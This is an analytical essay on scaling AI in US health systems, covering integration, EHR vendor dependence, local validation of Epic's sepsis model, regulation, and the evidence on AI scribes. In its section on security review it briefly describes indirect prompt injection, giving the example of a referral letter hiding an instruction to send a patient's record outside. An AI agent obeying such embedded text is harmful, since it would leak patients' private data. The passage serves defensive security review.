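The work of connecting AI tools to other systems grows quickly with the number of tools. A health system with *n* AI tools and *m* other systems needs *n* × *m* links if it connects each tool separately to each system. It needs *n* + *m* links if every tool and every system connects once to a shared layer. For 12 tools and 8 systems, that is 96 links with separate connections and 20 with a shared layer.

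This comparison flatters the shared layer, because few tools need all eight systems. A note-taking tool may need only the EHR and the appointment calendar. The layer itself also takes work to build. Suppose each link takes an engineer four weeks and the layer takes 200 weeks:

| | Separate links, 8 systems per tool | Separate links, 3 systems per tool | Shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 96 | 36 | 20 |
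| Weeks to build the links | 384 | 144 | 80 |
| Weeks to build the layer | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total engineer-weeks | 384 | 144 | 280 |

If each tool connects to three systems, the shared layer takes almost twice as much work as separate links. It may still save work later. When the health system replaces its EHR, engineers rebuild one link instead of twelve, and a thirteenth tool needs only one new link. The hospital can also control access and keep logs in one place. However, it must permanently employ people to run the layer, and an outage there stops all twelve tools.

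Stanford chose a shared layer, ChatEHR. By July 2026, 60% of its usage came from automated tasks that connect through APIs rather than from clinicians typing questions, according to Shah Lab's project page, *ChatEHR*, which shows that developers are reusing the layer. They also plan to connect outside vendors' tools through it, so they would not need a custom set-up for each one.

Health systems can also buy some or all of the middle layer from companies that sell ready-made connectors, including Google. Or they can use an open standard such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting language models to other software. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) used MCP to connect a model to the EHR database at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo and tested it on six tasks from the infection control team. They still had to write custom tools for the hospital's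 database. With a common format, each new AI tool doesn't need its own connection, but someone who knows the hospital's data has to build the first one.

### Dependence on the EHR vendor

An AI feature from the EHR vendor avoids much of this work. The user has already logged in, the patient's record is open, and the vendor controls what its own software can write to it. An outside company has to arrange login, access to the open record, and permission to write to it through the hospital's IT department and the vendor's APIs, and retest its connection whenever the vendor changes those APIs.

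This advantage may help explain why hospitals with an Epic EHR are more likely to use generative AI. Stanford, Duke and Saint-Luc all use Epic and put their own tools inside it. A large vendor can therefore compete with outside tools and also make them easier to connect. The published accounts contain less information about hospitals that use a smaller company's EHR.

Hospitals also depend on vendors for the new payer APIs. WEDI's director told TechTarget that payers and providers must be able to rely on their vendors and clearinghouses, the companies that relay claims between them. For *Prior authorization in the real world*, Hughes (2026) interviewed an Epic vice president about the industry's progress before the deadline.

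Organisations that write their own software can change it more freely. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes how Taipei Medical University added a language model to a nursing system that it had developed itself and used in three hospitals. Its nurses and engineers could redesign the handover form to suit the model. A hospital that buys its EHR has to ask the vendor for such a change and may wait for the next release.

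The vendor's own AI has limits too. It works best with data in that vendor's EHR, so it is less useful when the health system has just bought a hospital that uses another one. The hospital may also have little say over which model the tool uses, whereas Stanford's staff could choose among 18 models in SecureGPT. And once thousands of clinicians rely on a built-in tool, the health system has less bargaining power when the vendor raises its price, because switching to an outside product would require the integration work it originally avoided.

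## Testing, approving and monitoring AI at each site

Once a tool can reach the right records, a health system still has to decide whether to trust it with patients. Hughes's item on the November report names cost and technical complexity as the obstacles and doesn't mention this work. But this work ranked first when Google Cloud's infrastructure survey asked IT managers about their top challenges in scaling inference, with 79% choosing something from the group "security, governance, and operations". The group that includes budgets and fit with existing systems and the group for model speed and tuning each got 64%.

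This lead may come partly from how Google Cloud grouped the answers. If a group contains five answers and 27% of managers choose each one independently, 79% will choose at least one. With three answers, only 61% will. The published results don't give the number of answers in each group, so the 79% doesn't show that governance is a bigger obstacle than cost.

The survey also has no separate results for healthcare. Hospitals share most of a retailer's security concerns, but they also have to test whether a tool works on their own patients, and their errors can kill people. That could make governance a bigger obstacle for them than for the average company. But hospitals have long had committees that approve new drugs and equipment, so they have more existing oversight to build on.

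### From first review to withdrawal

Suppose the imaginary health system with 3,000 clinicians runs twelve hospitals. For each new AI tool, its staff would go through roughly these steps:

| Step | Who does it | What they check | How the work grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security review | Privacy and security officers | Where patient data goes, who can see it, how the tool withstands attacks | With each tool and each major update |
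| Local validation | Data scientists and clinicians | Accuracy on the hospital's own past patients | With tools × sites |
| Silent trial | Data scientists and IT staff | What the tool would have produced on live data | With tools × sites |
| Approval | A committee | Expected benefit, risks, who is responsible | With each tool |
| Training | Department heads | Whether users know what the tool gets wrong | With the number of users |
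| Monitoring | Data scientists and department heads | Accuracy, number of alarms, complaints | With tools × sites, every year |
| Withdrawal | The committee and IT staff | Whether the tool has fallen below an agreed minimum | With tools × sites |

Security reviewers have to consider attacks that ordinary software doesn't face. Google Cloud warns about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, a referral letter could contain a hidden instruction to send the patient's record to an outside address.

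Local validation means testing a model on an organisation's own patients and workflows before relying on it. Data scientists can test a tool that predicts an illness by running it on last year's patients and counting the cases it caught and missed. A tool that summarises notes is harder to test because there is no single correct summary, so clinicians have to compare the summaries with the notes. They can easily miss rare errors. If one summary in 500 omits a drug allergy, reviewers who check 200 summaries have a 67% chance of seeing no such error. At 1,000 summaries a day, the error would happen about twice a day.

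In a silent trial, the tool runs on current patients but clinicians don't see the results. This can reveal problems that don't show up in old data, such as a blood result that reaches the tool an hour late. It also keeps the tool from influencing its own test. Once clinicians see a sepsis alert, they may order more cultures and antibiotics, and researchers often use those orders to decide which patients had sepsis.

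The approving committee doesn't have to review every AI tool. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes the committee at UW Health in Wisconsin, which oversees tools that affect clinical care but not, for example, a model that predicts whether a bill will be paid. The committee may also leave out approved medical software that the hospital can't modify and whose performance is well known. When it reviews a tool, it considers the alarm rate, fairness and cost-effectiveness as well as accuracy.

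Monitoring work grows the most because approved tools accumulate. A model can become less accurate when the hospital changes a laboratory machine, rewrites a form or starts treating different patients. If the imaginary health system adds six tools a year at all twelve hospitals, and checking each tool takes eight hours per hospital per year, monitoring takes 576 hours in the first year and 1,728 in the third, which is nearly a full-time job.

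Small hospitals also have too few cases to tell quickly whether a model has become less accurate. Suppose a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a quarter and its model normally catches 60% of them, or 12. If the rate fell to 45%, the model would catch nine, but chance alone often shifts the count by two or three. At a hospital with 200 cases, the count would fall from 120 to 90, which is far too large a drop to be chance. The small hospital would need years of data to detect the same decline, however much it spent on monitoring.

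### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. In 2021 Wong, Otles and other researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations. As *Augmentation or erosion* recounts, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Clinicians hadn't recognised how poorly it performed because they see alerts one patient at a time.

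Results elsewhere varied widely. A common measure of such models is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 2021 test found an AUC of 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across several studies. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models, not only the one for sepsis, generally performed worse in outside studies than in Epic's own figures.

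Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They set each version's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the original, and the new version did better at every site.

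By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the original, four years after the study that criticised it. Switching a tool off is hard once clinicians depend on it, which is why the four health systems in the 2026 study couldn't run both versions silently side by side.

### Why an alert can get worse at another hospital

Tufts Medicine, which has three hospitals near Boston, ran the new version silently from August to October 2024. Tuttle and colleagues found that sepsis occurred in 3.3% of 31,951 hospitalisations. At the threshold that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model flagged 62% of patients who developed sepsis (its sensitivity) and raised a false alarm for 12.4% of those who did not (a specificity of 87.6%).

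The share of flagged patients who really have the condition depends on these two figures and on the prevalence, which is how common the condition is:

> share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the health system then installs the model at a hospital where only 1% of patients develop sepsis, and the sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For 10,000 hospitalisations at each site, the numbers are:

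| | Prevalence 3.3% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 330 | 100 |
| Correct alerts (62% of them) | 205 | 62 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,670 | 9,900 |
| False alarms (12.4% of them) | 1,199 | 1,228 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 14.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms per correct alert | 5.9 | 19.8 |

The number of false alarms rises only slightly, but far fewer alerts identify real cases. If a nurse spends ten minutes on each alert, finding one real case takes just over an hour at the first hospital and about three and a half hours at the second. Nurses may start ignoring alerts if 19 out of 20 are false. To get back to about six false alarms per correct alert without missing more cases, the model would need a specificity of 96.3% at the second hospital. Raising the alert threshold would increase specificity, but the model would miss more cases.

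In practice, sensitivity and specificity also change from site to site, as Wong and colleagues' results show:

| Health system | Sepsis prevalence | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | False alarms among patients without sepsis | False alarms per correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | About 7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | About 3 |
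| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | About 3 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | About 4 |

Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, but Michigan had the most false alarms per correct alert. The model raised false alarms for 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis. At that rate, MetroHealth would have had about 15 false alarms per correct alert. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is more common at specialist centres.

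A hospital therefore can't work out its alarm rate from its prevalence alone or safely copy another hospital's settings. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The ratio of false to correct alerts also depends on how a hospital counts them. Tuttle and colleagues got their figure of six false alarms per correct alert by treating each hospitalisation as one result. But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. When they judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts per correct one. A committee that saw only the first figure might approve an alert that nurses would find unbearable.

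### How many hospitals test their models

In 2023, 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, according to the Academic Pediatric Association's *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). A bias test checks whether a model works worse for some groups of patients, such as those of a particular race or age.

The shares of hospitals testing their models for accuracy and bias rose in 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, from ONC, the federal office for health IT, uses the AHA's survey and covers 1,587 hospitals with predictive AI in their EHR. Of these, 71% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias. Counting hospitals that had tested only some of their models raises the shares to 82% and 74%. Most of the others, 15% of all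 the hospitals on accuracy and 21% on bias, said they didn't know.

Everson and colleagues analysed the same survey but included hospitals whose models work outside the EHR. Among these 1,752 hospitals, 47% tested most of their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after deployment. Another 33% did none of the three for most of their models.

These figures probably overstate how much testing happens at each site. As with the adoption question, a small hospital could answer yes because its parent company tested the model, even if only at a large hospital in another city. The four-site comparison shows that such a test may reveal little about how the model performs at the small hospital. The questions also covered only predictive AI, although more hospitals now use generative AI, for which testing methods are less developed.

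ONC reports that 74% of hospitals held more than one group accountable for evaluating predictive AI. The most common groups were a dedicated committee (66%) and department heads (60%). IT staff were accountable at only 41% of hospitals, though they are often the ones who could extract the data for a test.

Many hospitals also lack a suitable place to test. Pennic reports that in the CCM and KLAS survey of 27 health systems, 92% tested AI before deploying it, but only 44%, or about 12, had a dedicated data environment for testing, such as a copy of the live system. Seventeen respondents complained of relying on spreadsheets and other manual work, which might be enough for one pilot but not for nine tools at twelve hospitals.

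### Tools that nobody approved

Some AI never goes through any of these steps. Imprivata's survey of 250 American healthcare leaders found that 72% of organisations had AI tools or agents deployed without formal IT approval "at least occasionally", according to Pennic. An independent firm, Vanson Bourne, carried out the survey, but Imprivata sells access controls, so it benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved AI.

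The headline on Pennic's article, that 72% of organisations "run unapproved AI", overstates the survey answers. An organisation would count if one department had tried one tool without asking IT, even if the department's own managers had approved it. The figure doesn't measure how many employees use such tools or whether they enter patient data. Most large organisations plausibly do have some unapproved use, because a doctor needs only a web browser to paste notes into a public chatbot. In the same survey, 86% of leaders were confident that they could fully control AI agents, which is hard to reconcile with the 72%.

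### Rules in late 2026

No single American regulator approves all healthcare AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues explain in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance covers governance, privacy, security, bias and the reporting of safety problems, and that it isn't binding. In April 2026, the Academic Pediatric Association noted that the Joint Commission had not yet made the guidance part of its accreditation requirements.

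In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary AI certification. Any healthcare organisation can apply, even one the commission doesn't accredit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. CHAI published playbooks to help applicants prepare. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the eight areas they cover, including risk assessment and managing outside suppliers.

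Hackensack Meridian Health announced on 29 July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). Its note summariser was already in use at scale, but the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not individual products, so it is not evidence that the summariser is accurate.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January, explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a device. It must meet four conditions:

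- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as notes, single test results and guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision or offers recommendations, and doesn't replace the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the reasons for a recommendation independently.

Software for urgent decisions fails the last condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. CITI Program, a training provider, lists stroke and sepsis alerts among the tools that remain devices. Software that summarizes a patient's notes would usually not count as a device if the doctor can check the summary against the originals. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts a patient's future heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but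 it does intend to if the same software predicts a heart attack within 24 hours.

The FDA's commissioner presented the guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA kept many of its existing policies. Either way, hospitals have to check many tools that no regulator has examined. They also have to test regulated tools locally, since Joint Commission (2025) warns that even FDA-approved software can disrupt clinical work and lead to errors.

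State laws add different duties. Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required hospitals and clinics to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's care, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. California's SB 1120, which took effect at the same time, bars health insurers from letting AI alone deny care on medical grounds. Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients about the use of AI in their care since January 2026. A health system with hospitals in both states may therefore need different patient notices for the same tool.

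### Does review delay good tools or stop bad ones?

If a summariser would save each of 3,000 clinicians five minutes a day, they lose 15,000 hours during a review that takes 60 working days, on top of the reviewers' pay. Small hospitals may never complete a review. The Academic Pediatric Association argues that an independent bias audit may be beyond their expertise and resources, so they are more likely to trust the vendor's assurances. If approval takes too long, staff may also turn to tools that nobody has reviewed.

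Google Cloud makes the opposite argument, that organisations with mature governance adopt AI faster. It cites a study that it produced with the Cloud Security Alliance, and it sells governance software. Everson and colleagues' data on hospitals give each side some support. They compared how many of the three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) hospitals did on most of their predictive models with their use of generative AI in the EHR in 2024:

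| Checks on most predictive models | Used generative AI | Planned to within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% |
| One | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 40% | 40% |

Hospitals that did all three checks were less likely to be using generative AI than those that did one or two, but much more likely to be planning to use it. This is consistent with thorough review delaying a tool by some months without blocking it. But hospitals that did no checks used generative AI least, so skipping review evidently didn't put them ahead. They may have had less money and fewer specialists for both review and AI. These shares are not adjusted for other differences between the hospitals, which could explain part of the pattern.

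The sepsis model is the best evidence that hospitals need review, because a test on past patients could have exposed its weaknesses before it interrupted any nurses. But many organisations kept the original version after researchers published the results, so the case is weaker evidence that review stops bad tools. A health system can reduce both problems by matching the review to the risk, as UW Health does. A model that predicts unpaid bills can go live after a security check, which leaves the data scientists more time to test the sepsis alert at all twelve hospitals.

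## AI note-taking, a use that moved past pilots

Health systems have taken at least one kind of AI tool, the AI scribe, through budgeting, integration and committee review and given it to thousands of clinicians. A scribe listens to a patient visit and drafts the clinical note. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates healthcare technology, studied the early buyers. Its *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) counted about 60 scribes in use and concluded that no technology in recent memory had scaled so fast in healthcare without a regulation requiring it. Executives from several scribe companies sat on the taskforce behind that assessment, but later figures also show rapid growth.

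After the patient agrees to be recorded, the clinician starts an app on a phone. Speech-recognition software transcribes the conversation, and a language model picks out the medical content and arranges it as a note. Some products also suggest billing codes. The software places the draft in the EHR, where the clinician reads, corrects and signs it. Errors can enter at each step. The software may transcribe the name of a drug incorrectly, or the model may list diabetes among the patient's conditions because she mentioned that her sister has it.

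### How many clinicians use one

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) pooled data from five academic health systems that introduced AI scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. The sample included 552 clinicians with a scribe at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), 453 at Emory Healthcare, 385 at Mass General Brigham, 342 at the University of California, Davis, and 77 at Yale New Haven. Some of these systems had more users than the sample includes. HealthDay's *Ambient documentation technology helps to reduce clinician burnout* (2025) reports that 873 clinicians enrolled in a pilot at Mass General Brigham, which is more than the number of doctors at many hospitals.

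UW Health in Wisconsin tested an AI scribe with 66 practitioners and then expanded its use. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026), two of the trial's researchers, reported 556 users in January 2026 and a target of 800. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* already puts the number at about 800. Clinicians used the scribe for 64% of the notes it could have drafted. Northwestern Medicine began an enterprise-wide rollout with the scribe company Abridge in 2026, according to *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout* (Pennic, 2026).

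Many clinicians who have an AI scribe don't use it much. Of the 1,809 in the five-system study, 577 (32%) used it for at least half of their visits or notes. The true share is probably higher, because 452 clinicians had no usage data. Among the 1,357 who did, the share was 43%.

### Why scribes met fewer obstacles

The cost of a scribe is easy to forecast when the vendor charges a fixed fee per clinician. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* lists commercial products starting at $99, presumably per clinician per month. At an assumed $200 a month, a health system with 3,000 clinicians would pay $7.2 million a year. Vendors can offer a fixed fee because a visit limits how much text the model has to process. A 15-minute conversation is roughly 3,000 tokens, and reading it and writing a 1,000-token note would cost under two cents at the November price of Gemini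 4 Argon, not counting speech recognition.

A scribe also needs few connections to hospital systems. Its main input is the conversation, and its output goes to one place in the EHR. PHTI found that vendors' existing links to the leading EHRs were a key factor in adoption. All five systems in Rotenstein and colleagues' study used Epic. Doctors in Alberta used scribes without a direct link by pasting each note into the EHR.

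Every draft note already has a reviewer, the clinician who was in the room and checks it while the visit is still fresh. Clinicians review the note instead of writing it, whereas checking an agent's prior authorization request may mean paying someone to review evidence they have never seen. The health system leaders on PHTI's taskforce considered the risks to patients manageable because clinicians review the drafts. That judgment depends on clinicians continuing to read closely after months of good drafts.

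Finally, scribes benefit the clinicians who use them. Research cited by PHTI found that one in five physicians spends eight or more hours a week in the EHR outside working hours. At many organisations, clinicians asked their leaders for scribes. One taskforce member explained the decision to scale without first working out the financial return by saying that the doctors were "immensely happy and that was enough of a strategy".

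PHTI adds that AI scribes threatened few jobs, because most health systems didn't use human scribes at scale. UW Health was an exception, and the number of its practitioners using virtual scribes (people who take notes remotely) fell from 250 to 35.

### What the randomised trials found

Volunteers who like new technology may save time for reasons unrelated to the tool, so the best evidence comes from trials that assign scribes at random. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial funded partly by the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). UW Health ran a trial of Abridge's scribe, and *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Duke that compared two products.

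| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Time spent on notes | Burnout measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | 238 physicians | Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or usual note-taking | 9.5% less with Nabla, no significant change with DAX | Improved with both |
| UW Health | 66 practitioners | Three groups starting at different times | About 20 minutes less per day | Improved |
| Duke | 160 clinicians | Two scribes, with each group switching between them | One product saved 3 minutes a day more than the other | Improved with both |

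The UCLA savings were small. eMarketer's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reports savings of 23 seconds per note for Nabla and five for DAX, compared with the control group. These averages cover all the physicians' notes, but physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If the whole Nabla saving came from visits where physicians used it, they saved about 78 seconds per note in those visits.

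DAX saved no measurable time, but its users' work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Nabla users' exhaustion fell by 0.23 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Since DAX users felt relief without saving time, saved time can't fully explain it. Listening to a patient without typing may be less tiring even if the note takes just as long to finish. The physicians also knew whether they had a scribe, and people who get a tool they wanted may report feeling better regardless of what it does.

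UW Health's practitioners saved more time, probably in part because they used the scribe for a median of 71% of their notes. UW Health's press release puts the saving at 30 minutes a day, while Afshar and Baumann's slides put it at 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes, after they removed the most extreme 0.5% of measurements. The reduction in after-hours work was not significant once the top 3% of its measurements were removed. The share of participants with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Cheng (2026) points out in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* that professional fulfilment, the trial's other main measure, didn't improve significantly.

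The Duke trial can show which scribe clinicians preferred, but everyone in it had a scribe, so the fall in burnout was measured only by comparing before and after.

UCLA's physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. They used a scribe in roughly 15,000 visits and reported one mild adverse event, which suggests that serious harm is uncommon, but physicians don't report errors they overlook. UW Health's researchers scored 7,966 notes, apparently using a language model as the judge, and the notes averaged 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.6 for thoroughness, though a small number could still be dangerous.

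### Larger studies and the dispute over evenings

Rotenstein and colleagues compared the 1,809 clinicians who had a scribe with 6,772 who did not, before and after the scribes were introduced. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation, a reduction of about 10%, and 13 fewer minutes in the EHR overall. Clinicians who used it for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation. These results and those from The Permanente Medical Group are close to the better result in the UCLA trial. The group saved 15,000 hours over 2.5 million uses, or about 22 seconds per use, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*.

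AI scribes look far better in simulated visits. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, they cut primary care providers' documentation time by 69%. A hospital that bought a scribe based on such a test would expect about seven times the saving that the five health systems got. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme in two emergency departments where human scribes cut documentation time by 36%, which is also more than the five health systems saved with AI.

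The studies differ most on evening work. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians at six health systems and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout* reports that after-hours documentation fell by 0.9 hours and that several of the study's authors had ties to Abridge. Bruce (2026) reports in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* that after-hours work there fell by up to 16.6%, with smaller reductions in other results.

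Rotenstein and colleagues found no significant change in after-hours work in their main analysis, and the Duke trial found no meaningful difference either. The six-system study had no comparison group, so I would normally trust it less than these two.

 But some of Rotenstein and colleagues' alternative analyses did show a decrease, so the question remains open.

Researchers in Singapore observed nine clinicians and timed their work (Tan, 2026, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*). The clinicians spent 4.5 minutes per consultation on documentation with a scribe and 5.3 minutes without one. With the scribe, they looked at the patient for 77% of the time, compared with 70% without it. The total time per patient didn't change significantly, so the clinicians seem to have spent the saved time on the patient.

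AI scribes can also create work for other clinicians. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study in which documentation time fell modestly but notes grew longer. Longer notes give the next clinician more to read, and they cost more to search with AI tools billed by the token.

The evidence on whether AI scribes save time is still weak. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pooled studies of scribes, rates it as low certainty, and its estimate is compatible with both a large saving and a moderate increase in time.

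### Whether a scribe pays for itself

PHTI concluded in 2025 that scribes appeared to reduce burnout, that evidence on time saved and visit numbers was mixed, and that it was too early to judge their effect on billing. Estimates of extra revenue have since appeared, and they differ sixfold:

| Source of the estimate | Extra revenue per clinician per month | Result at an assumed fee of $200 |
|---|---|---|
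| Five academic health systems | $167 | Loss of $33 |
| UCSF study | About $250 | Gain of $50 |
| One health system using the scribe Suki | $1,004 | Gain of $804 |

The $167 comes from Rotenstein and colleagues, who applied Medicare's payment rates to all visits and consider the figure conservative because private insurers usually pay more. Clinicians with a scribe saw about half a visit more per week, or roughly two a month, which could account for much of the money. Advisory Board (2026) reports the UCSF result as roughly $3,000 a year. The $1,004 comes from a KLAS Research case study of Suki's customers, cited in PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), and vendors have little reason to publicise customers who gained nothing. An earlier comparison at Atrium Health found no significant financial difference between 112 clinicians with DAX and 103 without, according to Becker's Hospital Review's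 *Does AI make clinicians more efficient?*.

UW Health got a more certain return by cutting its spending on virtual scribes by $4.4 million. Health systems that never paid for human scribes can't make that saving. They might save money if less burnout leads fewer doctors to resign, but in 2025 PHTI found too little evidence to say whether it does.

### How fuller notes raise total spending

American insurers pay for an office visit according to its level, from 1 to 5, which depends on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the length of the visit. The doctor's note is the evidence for the level. If a doctor manages a patient's diabetes and high blood pressure but writes up only the diabetes, the hospital may bill level 3 for a visit that qualified for level 4. An AI scribe that records both conditions raises the bill without changing the care.

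Suppose a clinic has 40 clinicians and 100,000 visits a year, half at level 3, for which insurers and patients pay $90, and half at level 4, for which they pay $130. Scribes at $200 per clinician per month cost $96,000 a year, and the fuller notes move 5,000 visits from level 3 to level 4. Insurers then respond by cutting the level 4 payment by $4 for every clinic:

| | Revenue without scribes | Revenue with scribes, less their cost |
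|---|---|---|
| Original payments | $11,000,000 | $11,104,000 |
| Level 4 payment cut by $4 | $10,800,000 | $10,884,000 |

Before the cut, insurers and patients pay the clinic with scribes $200,000 more for the same visits. The vendor gets $96,000 of that and the clinic keeps $104,000. After the cut, clinics with and without scribes both earn less than they did originally, but those with scribes are still better off. Each clinic therefore has a reason to buy scribes even if clinics as a group end up poorer.

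Total spending rises whether the old notes left out too much or the new ones exaggerate, but the difference matters for deciding who is at fault. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* argues that better documentation is the more likely explanation. At six health systems that adopted AI scribes, the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024.

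That rise is poor evidence for or against an effect from scribes. Trilliant Health had no comparison group, the rules for setting visit levels changed in 2021, and most scribes came into use near the end of the period. Its earlier analysis found that the share of level 4 visits across physicians' offices rose from 38.5% to 45% between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase might have happened without scribes.

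Insurers have produced larger numbers. Blue Health Intelligence, a data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, attributed $2.3 billion of extra spending over three years to hospitals' AI-enabled coding, according to HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). About $663 million of that was for inpatient care, where bills also depend on software other than the scribes doctors use in clinics. AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to the ageing population. Blue Health Intelligence and the AHA each represent a side in the payment dispute.

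In private, insurers and providers are closer to agreement. PHTI brought health systems, insurers, vendors and investors together in January 2026. Its director, Caroline Pearson, told reporters that participants found it "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity", meaning that providers bill for more complex care. Axios also reports that insurers and providers in the group agreed that this increase is happening.

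Some insurers now use algorithms to lower claims that look too high. Several have paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors objected, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict them. PHTI warns that across-the-board cuts could hurt providers without scribes, who are more often small, rural or independent. Patients also pay through higher premiums, and Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* points out that those who are uninsured or have a high deductible pay directly. The consulting firm PwC expects the cost of treating the same patient under employers' plans to rise by 9% in 2027, with AI coding tools the fastest-growing cause, according to Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026).

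### From scribes to agents

AI scribes show that healthcare can scale AI. Health systems also don't always wait for a proven return, since many bought scribes while the evidence that they saved time or money was mixed. It's harder to tell which advantage mattered most, because scribes combined a predictable fee, few connections to other systems, a clinician who reviewed each note, and grateful users.

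An agent that handles prior authorizations has few of these advantages. Its cost varies with the number of steps, it needs access to several organisations' systems, and the clinician who ordered the scan may never see what it sends. The agent may also submit a request before anyone catches a mistake, whereas a scribe's note stays a draft until someone signs it. Insurers can respond with their own software, and participants in PHTI's 2026 workshop described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiplied the messages about a single request. Each round of submission costs a provider an estimated $20 to $30 and an insurer $40 to $50, and PHTI found that AI had not yet lowered the total cost.

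Scribe companies are trying to expand into prior authorization. Abridge is working with Highmark on approvals during the visit itself, using the conversation as evidence. Optum and Cleveland Clinic piloted a different product and reported 68% fewer denials caused by missing information, but PHTI considers such projects too narrow to scale yet. Four large American insurers require prior authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes between them, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes. An authorization agent therefore has to follow each insurer's rules, while a scribe can write the same note whoever insures the patient.

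## Google's remedy of a single platform

For work like this, Google Cloud proposes Gemini for healthcare, an AI agent for health systems and payers. Google announced it on 10 November 2026, six days before Hughes's item on the report. In the announcement, Kurian wrote that healthcare organisations need "a single, secure, governed orchestration layer", meaning one piece of software that coordinates work between their existing systems.

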